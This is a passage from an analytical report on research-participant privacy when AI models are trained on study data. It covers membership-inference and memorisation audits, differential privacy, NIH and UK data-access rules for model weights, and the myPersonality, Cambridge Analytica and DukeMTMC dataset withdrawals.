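The 40.2% comes from an experiment by German, Antebi and colleagues (2025). In *Tab-MIA*, they fine-tuned four open models on half of their tables using QLoRA, the method also used for Centaur, then tried to distinguish those tables from the half they had held back. Their best attack focuses on the fifth of the text that the model predicted least well.

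The table below shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC is the chance that the attack gives a higher familiarity score to a random table from the training half than to a random table from the other half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Passes through the data | AUROC, Wikipedia tables | Training tables caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, US census records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 10.6% | 55.1% |
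| 2 | 78.6% | 22.8% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 40.2% | 71.1% |

The number of training passes makes a big difference to how much a model memorises. The Helmholtz group trained Centaur for a single pass, which should have limited memorisation. But Centaur is nearly nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and larger models tended to leak more. After three passes over housing data, the attack scored 87.8% on that Llama and 77.2% on one with 3 billion parameters.

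The census figures come from the data most like a psychology study's, but they don't measure the risk to one person. German and colleagues tested blocks of 20 people at a time, so an attacker with only one person's row would probably do worse.

Their results also show that running only one attack could falsely reassure a team. When they presented the housing data as HTML, the code behind web pages, the attack that usually worked best scored 50.6% against a model called Mistral, which is no better than guessing. The simplest attack scored 61.7% on the same model.

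With health records, it is also hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient's data, because it can guess a great deal from general medical knowledge. A model that continues a history of diabetes with a prescription for insulin may only have learned that insulin treats diabetes. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish memorisation from this kind of knowledge. They trained a model from scratch on the de-identified hospital histories of 228,508 patients, each converted into a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and compared its behaviour on those patients with its behaviour on others.

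When they showed the model up to 400 codes from a patient's history and asked for the next 100, it was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. They then took 600 patients diagnosed with depression, half of them from the training data, gave the model just enough of each history to identify the patient uniquely, and let it continue each one 20 times. At the stage of training when the model predicted best, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. This is reassuring, though the prompts were short and some diagnoses came so late in the history that the model may never have reached them.

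The most informative test used a canary, which is made-up information that researchers plant in training data to see whether a model retains it. Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model on the same histories with a random letter, A or B, at the end of each. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict the letter, so doing better than chance must come from memorisation. Given one training patient with an A and one with a B, the model ranked them correctly 54.9% of the time, compared with 50% for patients it had never seen. When the researchers deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, the figure was 100%.

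The large model therefore retained a little information about its patients, and the small one memorized almost everyone's letter. Many behavioural studies have closer to 1,000 participants than to 228,508, so a team that trains a model on a single study for many passes should expect it to memorize participants' data. A single random letter is also very little information, and the large model might retain more about an unusual patient. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) considers the risk to vulnerable subgroups as well as to patients in general, and its tests are available as a free toolkit.

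Fine-tuned medical chatbots also seem to leak a little information about their training data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports "limited but measurable privacy leakage" from Llemr, a model that answers clinical questions.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It applies to a training procedure M that involves some randomness. The procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible trained models,

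P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Replacing Ana's data with somebody else's can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The parameter ε (epsilon) therefore limits how much her data can influence the model, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The parameter δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where this limit fails.

The formula limits how well membership inference can work. If δ is negligible and an attack wrongly flags 5% of people who aren't in the training data, it can correctly flag at most 5% × e^ε of the people who are.

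| ε | Most that any attack can catch at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% (guessing) |
| 0.5 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |

If German and colleagues had trained their model with ε = 2 for each table, no attack could have identified 40.2% of the tables. At ε = 3, the upper limit is above 95%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection against this kind of attack, although real attacks may identify far fewer tables than the limit allows.

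The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether it covers a single row or a person. If a developer protects each of Ana's 100 choices with ε = 0.1, the guarantee for her whole session is a much weaker ε = 10. Anyone who advertises a small epsilon should state which of the two it applies to.

The protection comes from added noise, which makes results less accurate. For example, a pollster publishing the share of a group who answered yes can add random noise with an average size of 1/(nε), where n is the number of people in the group. With ε = 1, the published figure for 1,000 people is off by 0.1 percentage points on average, which hardly matters. For 20 people, the average error is 5 points. Lowering ε to 0.1 raises it to 50 points, which makes the figure useless. The loss of accuracy is therefore worst for small groups, about whom researchers often already have the least data.

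For a language model, the training program limits how far one person's data can move the parameters at each step, then adds noise to the step. No equally simple formula gives the resulting loss of accuracy, so a team has to train its model with and without the noise and compare. The noise should still reduce accuracy much less in a model trained on 200,000 people than in one trained on 200, although the model trained on 200 needs the protection more.

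### NIH pauses sharing

NIH keeps much of its human genomic data under controlled access. Researchers who want the data sign an agreement not to share them, or any "data derivatives", without approval. NIH's notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) classifies generative AI models developed with these data, and the models' parameters, as data derivatives.

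Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved the use. But until NIH issues further guidance, they may share a model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give it up when the project closes. They can ask to renew the project to keep the model longer.

The notice is inconsistent about training. In one passage, NIH lists training, along with sharing and retaining, as an activity that may expose the data and "thus, violates" the agreement. Later, it lets approved users continue training. Researchers can presumably rely on the later passage because it is more specific.

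The notice is about genomic data, but it also affects some behavioural data because the agreement covers data associated with the genomes. In a psychiatric study, that data could include diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the pause as temporary and attributed it to the risk that generative models will memorise and leak their training data. NIH asked how serious this risk was, which privacy technologies worked against attacks such as membership inference, and what else might help. It has since published the replies, according to its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*. But it does not appear to have issued the guidance, and the pause has now lasted about 20 months.

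Other parts of NIH have not settled whether the same definition applies to them. The National Institute of Mental Health runs an archive of clinical, genetic and brain imaging data. The March 2026 version of its agreement requires researchers to destroy all copies and "data derivatives" when their project closes, but does not mention AI models. A psychologist who trained a model on these data would have to delete it if the definition from the genomic notice applied, but cannot tell from the agreement whether it does.

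The ABCD Study, which follows adolescents, and the HBCD Study, which starts with younger children, are large American studies of brain development. Both forbid researchers to enter study data into tools such as ChatGPT. The HBCD Study's *Responsible Data Use* says this would leak data to people who have not signed the agreement. The HBCD guidance does not cover models that researchers train themselves.

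### The draft Controlled-Access Data Policy

In December 2025 NIH proposed a much broader rule about data. Under the draft that NIH (2025) put out for comment, researchers with NIH support would have to keep 11 types of human data under controlled access. Several of these are common in psychology and neuroscience:

- images of the head, including functional brain scans
- personal health data, which include symptoms, test results, exercise logs, and psychological and behavioural diagnoses and treatment
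- each participant's data from a clinical trial
- locations accurate to within 1,000 metres
- voice prints, gait and typing patterns, if they are enrolled in a system for recognising people

To provide controlled access, a repository would have to review each request in advance, check who is asking, restrict access from certain countries and meet a demanding security standard. User registration would not be enough, so TalkBank's arrangement for CHILDES would not qualify.

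Ana's 100 gambles are probably not on the list, though researchers would still have to consider whether such data needed controls. Her answers to a depression questionnaire would almost certainly be on it. Researchers could still post protected data openly if the consent form explicitly said the data would be shared without controls and the institution judged the risk to be very low. A form like Ana's could meet the first condition, but one that only mentioned "other researchers" could not.

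The draft policy would not apply to data that researchers had already shared, so the public studies in Psych-101 would stay public. Successors to Psych-101 would have fewer open clinical datasets to use. The draft does not mention AI models, so the status of weights trained on anything other than genomic data would remain unclear.

NIH received 142 comments from individual scientists, universities and organisations including ICPSR, TalkBank and PRIM&R. The first two in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) are typical of the complaints about security. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that scientists with fewer resources can't easily meet the standard, which "effectively prevents data sharing". Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who helps lead the ABCD Study, points out that the standard was designed for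 government information that could affect national security.

The standard has 110 controls, according to FABBS's *Public Comment from the Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences* (2026). FABBS, which represents 34 scientific societies, objects that the draft would protect someone's height and weight as strictly as far more revealing information, and would not distinguish identified from de-identified data. It expects the cost to lead some researchers to recruit smaller samples, and the extra barriers to slow replication studies. It would prefer several levels of security, based on how easily someone could re-identify the data and how much harm that would do.

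FABBS also reminds NIH that in 2014 it redefined clinical trials in a way that included basic behavioural research, so psychologists had to follow reporting rules designed for medical trials. NIH took 12 years to reverse the decision.

Neuroscientists made similar points in The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026). The ABCD consortium estimated that compliance could cost an institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Anita Jwa, who works with the open brain imaging archive OpenNeuro, considers the policy disproportionate because researchers remove faces from scans before sharing them, and recent work suggests that recognising people from such scans is harder than previously thought. She accepts that some datasets need controlled access, such as those with sensitive questionnaires or people with rare diseases.

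The critics are right that one standard for everything makes little sense. Their confidence in de-identification is less convincing, since a few personal details or a series of choices can be enough to link a record to a fuller copy. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) takes better account of this. It also wants rules based on risk, but stresses that the risk depends on what other data someone could link to a record and what they are able to do with those data. On that view, an unchanged file could need stricter controls as AI improves.

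NIH has not announced a decision on the proposals. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described them as under consideration.

### UK Biobank and UK LLC

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* describes the use of AI in research as reasonable and inevitable. A researcher who trains a model on UK Biobank participants' data owns the model's design and parameters. But the researcher must return any parameters derived from the data to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other approved researchers, as it does with other results.

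The researcher may also give the trained model to third parties, on more or less any reasonable terms, after checking what someone could do with it. Sharing is forbidden if the model could

- retrieve participants' data, in whole or in part
- generate equivalent data on individuals, whether "actual or synthetic"
- otherwise give people much the same research opportunities as the data themselves

Researchers must not enter participants' data into a publicly available generative model or post them on a site such as GitHub where such a model could access them.

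The word "synthetic" makes this rule much stricter than a ban on leaks. A model that estimates someone's risk of a stroke from a brain scan could comply with the rule. A model like Centaur is designed to behave like individual participants, so it would generate synthetic data on individuals even if it had memorised nobody's data. The large hospital model that Stibbe and colleagues trained would probably break the rule too, because it writes patient histories. UK Biobank may have intended this, because good synthetic records would let people do the research without applying for access. But the stricter rule protects UK Biobank's control over its data more than participants' privacy.

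The rule also relies on researchers, who usually want to publish, to check their own models for leakage. UK Biobank does not specify which attacks they should try or how much leakage is acceptable. European regulators at least expect developers to document their tests (Opinion 28/2024).

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) has a simpler policy. UK LLC combines data from British studies that follow people over many years and links the data to official records. Researchers analyse the data on its secure computer system, known as a trusted research environment, and take away only approved results. Its policy, updated in May 2026, lets them use AI methods there, but they can't bring in any model that has already been trained, even partly, and no AI model may leave "under any circumstances".

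Adding AI to an existing project requires a new application, because UK LLC classes AI as a novel or contentious method. UK LLC describes its policy as cautious and expects to relax at least the rule on what researchers can bring in, after consulting the studies and members of the public. The policy does not define an AI model, so it is unclear which statistical methods it covers, as with HRS's ban on AI tools.

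### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a team wants to predict how people with depression learn. It has task choices and questionnaire scores from 2,000 people and plans to use them to fine-tune Llama, the model the Helmholtz group fine-tuned to build Centaur. Suppose also that all three sources offer the same records, and that at NIH they come with genomes under controlled access.

| | NIH's 2025 notice | UK Biobank | UK LLC |
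|---|---|---|---|
| Can the team fine-tune Llama? | Yes, if NIH approves the use | Yes, on a private copy | No, because Llama is already trained |
| Can it publish the weights? | No | Probably not, because the model imitates individuals | No |
| Can another approved researcher get them? | Yes, as a collaborator | Yes, from UK Biobank | Not outside the secure system |
| Can the team keep them after the project? | No, unless it renews | Yes | Not outside the secure system |

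At UK LLC, the team could only train a model from scratch. With data from 2,000 people, the team would struggle to produce a model that could process the questionnaire's language, since Centaur's language ability comes from Llama.

For the team, the biggest practical difference between the NIH and UK Biobank rules is whether anyone can still test the model after the project ends. Suppose the team publishes a paper and closes the project, and a year later a critic suspects that the model ignores the instructions, as Liu and Ding did with Centaur. Under NIH's rule, nobody would still have the model. The critic could apply for the data and train a new one, but random differences in training would make it slightly different. Under UK Biobank's rule, the critic could apply for the parameters and test the original model.

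Returning the parameters would not be difficult, since a team that used QLoRA would only have to send the small added tables.

Leak test results would barely change how these rules apply. The team might train a model for one pass, try several attacks and find almost no leakage, or train for fifty passes and produce a model that reproduces people's answers. NIH and UK LLC would treat the two models identically. UK Biobank's rule depends on what the model can do, but the ban on synthetic data would probably apply to both.

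### Should weights count as data?

The best argument for treating a model's weights as data is that nobody can take back a published model. A team can test its model only against attacks that exist when it publishes, while attackers have years to develop better ones. *Biomedical data repositories require governance for artificial intelligence/machine learning applications* (Clayton, Rose and colleagues, 2025) points out that larger models are harder to check for embedded training data. It warns that individuals may still not be protected even if only models, and no data, leave a repository. The people in these datasets also agreed to controlled access, and might reasonably feel cheated if a downloadable model let others bypass it.

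But a rule that treats all weights as data is too blunt. In the canary tests, memorization ranged from a barely detectable trace to complete recall, depending mainly on how many people were in the data and how hard the researchers trained the model. Banning models that retain only a trace protects hardly anyone, prevents other scientists from checking the work, and makes them repeat expensive training. It also wastes some of what the participants gave, since most of them presumably joined a study hoping that people would use the results.

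It would be sensible to treat a model's weights as data until someone has shown that they are safe. UK Biobank requires researchers to return the weights, and other repositories could usefully copy this rule for every model. The rule makes sense even for models that leak training data, because approved researchers may see the underlying data anyway. Before weights are published, someone other than the developer should test them for leaks. Some repositories already have disclosure review boards that decide what people can download. These boards could ask for canaries, several different attacks, and results for the most exposed participants as well as the average. Developers who trained using differential privacy with a small epsilon for each person could reasonably face a lighter review.

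People can also be allowed to use a model without receiving its weights. Geneticists already upload DNA data to imputation servers, which fill in the gaps using a reference panel built from controlled data and return the results without releasing the panel. In its December 2025 proposals, NIH asked whether approved researchers should be able to run such servers, provided they guard against known attacks and a federal agency funds or operates the server. A language model could be offered through the same kind of interface. This would not stop membership inference by itself, because the attacks that German and colleagues used need only the model's output. But the operator could withhold the exact probabilities and notice when somebody sent thousands of suspicious queries.

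All of this needs staff, and Clayton and colleagues doubt that repositories have enough. They studied Bridge2AI, an NIH programme that funded four datasets designed for AI. One is completely open, while another contains records from 14 healthcare centres, which researchers can use only in its own cloud system. They found that repositories often lack the means to monitor users or enforce the terms, and that temporarily suspending someone's access is unlikely to deter misuse. They suggest, among other things, putting participants on the bodies that oversee the data.

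Rozenblit and colleagues want oversight to continue after a model leaves the place where it was trained. They call this model stewardship, and set four minimum requirements for models trained on health records. Developers should document where the training data came from, and test the model at other institutions before using it there. Somebody should monitor whether the model still works as medical practice changes, and responsibility should cover the model throughout its life, not just the original data.

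The proposal is mainly about whether a model works for patients unlike those it learned from, and none of its four requirements is a test for memorisation. The first requirement would still help participants. If Psych-101 had included a record of where each experiment's data came from and on what terms, a later user could have checked what participants had agreed to. The last requirement is harder to put into practice. Rozenblit and colleagues ask who would be the steward of a model trained on data from five health systems and used in 50, but do not propose an answer.

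## Datasets withdrawn after they had spread: myPersonality and DukeMTMC

Researchers were training models on people's data long before Centaur, and some of the datasets they used are no longer available from their official sources. Facebook banned the app behind myPersonality, a collection of personality tests and profiles, in 2018. Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a set of surveillance videos of its students, in 2019. By then, other people had copies of both.

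### A personality quiz with six million users

In 2007, David Stillwell launched myPersonality, a Facebook app that let people take real psychometric tests and see their scores immediately. According to the project's website, he was surprised when friends of friends began to join. He later ran it with Michal Kosinski, a psychology graduate student at the University of Cambridge. Six million people had taken a test by 2012, when the two closed the app because they had no time to maintain it.

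Users could take a test without giving researchers their Facebook profile. To donate it, they had to accept a consent statement and then confirm in a pop-up window. About 40% did so, according to The Psychometrics Centre, the Cambridge group where both men worked. Since most people declined, users seem to have understood that they had a choice.

Cambridge's ethics board had not reviewed the app. The university explained that Stillwell had started it before he joined the university, according to *Facebook data on 3 million users reportedly exposed through personality quiz* (2018), a reposted news story.

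The Psychometrics Centre says it anonymised the data and shared samples with registered academic collaborators, who produced more than 45 papers. Not all of the collaborators worked at academic institutions. SC Magazine counts more than 280 of them from nearly 150 institutions, including researchers at Facebook and Google.

One lecturer gave the login to students for a course project, and a student apparently posted it on GitHub. For four years, anyone could find it there with a simple web search. The Daily Dot reports that the login gave access to the test results, age, gender and relationship status of 4.3 million people (other reports put the number at three or four million), plus 22 million status updates from 150,000 of them. Those 150,000 people averaged about 147 updates each, and deleting a name does little to hide someone who has written that much about their life. Whether any outsider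 misused the login is unknown.

Facebook had suspended the app by mid-May 2018 and banned it that August. Stillwell's side replied that Facebook could not say which of its terms the app had broken, according to Fortune (2018). The ban achieved very little because the app had been closed for six years and Facebook could not recover the files that collaborators had downloaded.

### What people's Likes gave away

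The best-known models trained on these data predict private traits from Facebook Likes, the pages and posts a user has publicly approved of. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 different Likes. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, and entered 1 where the person had liked the item and 0 elsewhere. A standard technique then compressed each row into 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀, which capture Likes that tend to go together. Finally, they fitted ordinary regressions, such as

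age = α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

They tested each regression on people whose data had not been used to fit it. For traits with two categories, they reported the AUROC, which here is the chance that the model could tell apart two randomly chosen people, one from each category.

| Categories | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
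| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 60% |

The model's predictions of openness to experience, a personality trait, correlated at 0.43 with people's test scores. Scores from two sittings of the same test correlate at 0.50, so the Likes were nearly as informative as the test. The other personality traits were harder to predict.

Few of these predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model used weaker hints, such as whether a user had liked Britney Spears.

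The 88% is not the chance that the model is right about a particular man. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled gay. Suppose the model's scores follow a bell curve of the same width in each group, and someone sets the cut-off so that it wrongly flags 5% of straight men. The model would then identify about half of the gay men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 22 of the 43 who are gay and 48 of the 957 who are straight, so more than two-thirds of those it flagged would be straight. That is accurate enough for an advertiser, but it could also do terrible harm in a country that persecutes gay men. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could endanger someone's freedom or life.

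This was research, as the volunteers had agreed, but it also had a commercial side. According to the paper, Stillwell received revenue as the app's owner. The Daily Dot wrote that he and Kosinski were reportedly involved with a company that sold an ad-targeting tool based on the data.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) was a later, larger study, with 86,220 volunteers. Other researchers then obtained the personality scores its model had predicted for 9,327 users and used them in *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*. Deleting those users' Likes would not delete the scores.

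### Cambridge Analytica and the order to delete algorithms

The app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal was separate from myPersonality, though people often confuse the two. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, used his own app to collect the data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. He was also briefly a registered myPersonality collaborator.

The fullest official account comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which ruled against the company in November 2019. According to Commissioner Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the company had noticed the Psychometrics Centre's work on Likes and wanted to sell American campaigns something similar. Kogan was an attractive partner because his laboratory already had a Facebook app. Facebook was about to stop new apps from collecting data on users' friends but gave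 existing apps another year. Kogan set up a company separate from the university and converted the app.

A survey firm recruited Americans for a few dollars each. Half at first refused to share their Facebook data, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app did collect each person's Facebook user ID, which leads to their profile. About 250,000 to 270,000 people authorised the app, and through them it reached 50 to 65 million of their friends.

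Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' survey answers and Likes. He then used it to give personality scores to their friends, who had not answered the survey or consented. The partners matched the scores to voter records.

The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete the data and any work product derived from them "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations, and barred the company from using, selling or benefiting from any of it. An order with the same wording would cover the weights of a language model trained on such data. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019) reports that Kogan and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted similar duties in settlements to which the FTC gave final approval that December.

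The order is a weaker precedent for research participants than it sounds. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and never contested the case. The FTC acted because of a false promise, not because people hadn't consented to having an algorithm trained on their data. The researchers who compiled Psych-101 made no promises to the participants. A laboratory that promised confidentiality and then posted its data would be a closer match, but the law the FTC applied covers deception "in or affecting commerce", which does not obviously cover a free academic dataset.

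It also came late. Facebook had demanded deletion of the data after press reports in December 2015, and Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's affiliate certified that they had complied. But Phillips found that individuals or other organisations still had the data, or models based on them.

### Eight cameras at Duke

On one day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina recorded 85 minutes of video from each of eight campus cameras, choosing times when students would be walking between classes. They wanted to improve software that follows many people from one camera to the next. In 2016, they and Italian colleagues published the dataset, DukeMTMC, with more than two million frames showing around 2,000 people.

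The people recorded for DukeMTMC did not sign consent forms. Instead, the researchers put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, describing the project and giving an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased. Carlo Tomasi, the computer scientist who led the work, wrote in a letter to the student newspaper that nobody had asked for this (*Video analysis research at Duke*, The Duke Chronicle, 2019). The lack of requests is weak evidence of agreement, because students hurrying to class may not have read the posters, and a poster about motion analysis would not have led them to expect that people around the world could download the footage.

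Duke's ethics board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space", with data available only on request, a university spokesman said in The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The researchers instead recorded outdoors and put the files on a public website. Tomasi accepted full responsibility and did not blame the board, which he had failed to consult "at critical junctures".

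The board investigated only after the press reported who was using the videos, and the website came down on 25 April 2019. By then, Megapixels, a research project on surveillance datasets, had verified 143 citations by researchers in China, nearly half of the world total, and 57 by researchers in the United States. The users included two Chinese military academies and four companies that had reportedly supplied facial recognition to Chinese police. Tomasi said he had never worked on facial recognition. Duke's spokesman conceded that the university had "no way of knowing" what people had done with the data.

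### How the withdrawn data lived on

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined the effect of the takedown in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They took separate samples of papers citing DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M (about 10 million images of faces, which Microsoft withdrew in the same month), and another face dataset that is still available. They read 946 papers in total and recorded which version of the data each had used.

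| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original still available somewhere | None found | Yes |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 2 | 5 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on it | None found | 20 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| – of the original | 1 | 11 |
| – of a derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| – of a trained model | 0 | 26 |

The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the true totals for 2020 were probably about 365 and 270. Some of the researchers may have started their work before the takedown, but removing the original DukeMTMC did not stop researchers from using its images.

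Most of the DukeMTMC uses in the sample involved a derived dataset, DukeMTMC-ReID, which had 142 uses against 14 for the original. Other researchers had made it by cropping individual pedestrians out of the frames, for use in re-identification, or recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, software could do the cropping automatically, so making the new dataset cost far less than filming another campus. The students' images were used mainly for a task closer to surveillance than the one described on the posters.

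MS-Celeb-1M survived mainly through models trained on it. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found, only three kept that restriction. Nine had licences that permit commercial use and nine had no licence. A company could download one of these models and get most of the benefit of the photographs without handling them. The datasets derived from DukeMTMC kept its non-commercial terms, but a military academy can use the data within those terms.

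Part of the problem was that neither withdrawal came with instructions for people who already had the data. Duke's website disappeared, and Tomasi's explanation appeared in a student newspaper that few computer scientists abroad would read. Microsoft said only that its "research challenge is over". Peng and colleagues found people on Reddit asking where they could still get the files. The makers of TinyImages, a third dataset, handled this better by asking everyone to stop using it and delete their copies.

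Researchers also had a professional reason to keep using DukeMTMC-ReID. It had become a standard test, and a new method has to beat older ones on the same test. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, an ethics review in 2020 called the recording "non-consensual video surveillance" and objected to including the dataset in a paper that the scientific reviewers liked. The conference rules in *About Datasets* address the pressure to keep using such datasets by requiring authors to justify any use of a withdrawn dataset in detail and barring referees from demanding results on one.

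Researchers have continued to use DukeMTMC despite these efforts. In February 2026, *From Calibration to Refinement* reported results on DukeMTMC-ReID but noted that it "is not public". *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* used it in September, and *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* used it in November, with 702 people for training and 702 for testing. The test set may still include people who were first-year students when they were filmed on the Duke campus in 2014 and are now about 30.

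### What withdrawal can mean once a model exists

Suppose Ana asks a laboratory to withdraw her 100 gambles after it has trained a model on them. It can easily leave her out of future copies of the dataset. Removing her from existing copies is harder, but the laboratory can contact the people who have them if it knows who they are. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked videos for testing deepfake detectors, will go only to verified academic researchers, and its makers will record every recipient. If a participant withdraws, they will delete that person's recordings and any fakes made from their face or voice. They will also notify recipients, whose contract requires them to delete the same material. The procedure does not mention models that recipients have already trained.

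Retraining without Ana's data removes her influence from the new model completely. The Helmholtz group could do this for Centaur in under a week. Developers who plan ahead can make retraining faster, for example by dividing the participants among ten separate models and averaging the predictions. When Ana withdraws, they retrain only the model trained on her data, which takes half a day of computing instead of five days. This saves less time as more people withdraw, because ten people who withdraw at random will typically be spread over six or seven of the ten models. Each model is also trained on only a tenth of the data, which may make it less accurate.

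Machine unlearning is an attempt to make an existing model forget chosen records without retraining it from scratch. The simplest method reverses training for those records, shifting the parameters to raise the penalty on Ana's choices, while continuing to train on other people's so that the model stays useful. Ideally, nobody could then tell the model from one that had never been trained on her data.

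It is hard to know when to stop unlearning. Suppose the model's average penalty on Ana's choices is 0.40, and a model trained without her data would score 0.44. Unlearning should raise the penalty to 0.44 and no further. If it reached 0.69, the score for guessing between two options, the model would be unusually bad at predicting Ana's choices, and an attacker might conclude that she had been in the data and had asked to be removed. But the developer can only be sure of the 0.44 by training a model without her data, which unlearning was meant to avoid.

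Even the right score would not prove that her record was gone from the model, because a model can stop producing a record while its parameters still hold most of the information needed to produce it. By 2025, researchers had recovered supposedly unlearned text from language models by briefly training them on related material or by compressing their parameters to save memory. The random letters that Stibbe and colleagues attached to patients' histories would make a good test. The model should predict the letters no better than chance, both right after unlearning and after some further training on other data. Until a method passes a test like that on similar data, a consent form should not present unlearning as deletion.

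The laboratory could also delete the whole model. This makes sense when someone obtained all the training data by deceit, as Cambridge Analytica did, but it is disproportionate when one volunteer in 2,000 changes her mind. It also doesn't remove copies that other people have downloaded.

Whichever of these the laboratory chooses, anyone with a model of this kind can still use it on Ana. The regressions that Kosinski and colleagues fitted to 58,466 people would hardly change without her, and they would predict her politics from her Likes about as well as before. Kogan scored tens of millions of people who had no survey answers to withdraw. Withdrawal can protect a participant's record and end her contribution to a project she dislikes, but it can't stop others from making predictions about her.

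### Would present controls have prevented this?

Similar problems could still occur, even though archives now use contracts and secure computer systems, some funders restrict trained models, and conferences ask about ethics. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises developers to prepare for withdrawn datasets and to question where their data came from at every stage of a project.

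For controlled data, this reply is partly right. If myPersonality's collaborators had worked inside a system like UK LLC's, which lets only approved results out, a leaked password would probably have done much less damage. The Duke case supports the reply less, because the right controls already existed. The ethics board had required the researchers to record indoors and release the data only on request, and they followed neither requirement. The videos were public for more than two years before journalists prompted the board to look. A board today could miss the same kind of violation if it approves a plan but never checks the resulting website.

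The reply fails for data that anyone can download. myPersonality at least had a list of registered collaborators. Psych-101, the BabyLM text and the training part of Psych-201 have no complete list of recipients, so their compilers couldn't send a notice like BabelFake's. Derived versions are already accumulating. If the laboratory behind one of the 160 experiments in Psych-101 discovered that its consent form had promised confidentiality, the Helmholtz group would have to remove the experiment from both Psych-101 and Psych-201 and retrain Centaur. Models that other people had trained would not change.

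The likely harm from the transcripts is much smaller. A list of button presses reveals far less about a person than a face or 147 status updates, and these volunteers knew they were taking part in a study. The transcripts are also labelled by experiment, so a cooperative user could delete one study in minutes, whereas a student who wanted to be removed from DukeMTMC-ReID would first have to find herself among 36,411 images.

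Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset creators state whether their terms apply to trained models, decide in advance which derived versions need permission, and keep documentation in a permanent repository. These precautions are easy to take and would suit open psychology data. If a dataset is withdrawn, the repository can keep a notice explaining why where the data used to be, though only people who return to the page would see it. None of the 38 datasets the team examined had a permanent identifier.

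## Studies that asked participants about AI use

Researchers who collect new data can tell participants about AI use before the study starts, so they don't have to guess what an old consent form allowed. Several recent projects have done this, but they differ in what they let participants refuse.

### PRISM: rating chatbots

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 adults, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. Participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held about six conversations with language models. Two were about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that divides people in their country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

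Consent is easier in this study than in a gambling experiment, because it is fairly obvious to someone who spends an hour rating chatbots that researchers want to use the ratings to improve chatbots. Participants also read a short introduction to language models before they began.

Participants in PRISM mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed about how important it was for a model to share their values, with scores spread widely on both sides of an average of 54. Developers who train on PRISM therefore have to decide whose ratings to follow.

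Participants who know the purpose of a study may still be identifiable from its data. The dataset is public, and every rating links to a profile with the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence. The British and American samples had at least 300 people each, which leaves no more than 900 for the other 33 national samples, or about 27 each on average. In a group that small, a less common religion could be enough to identify someone and reveal what they told a chatbot about abortion or immigration.

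### Two-hour interviews and simulated people

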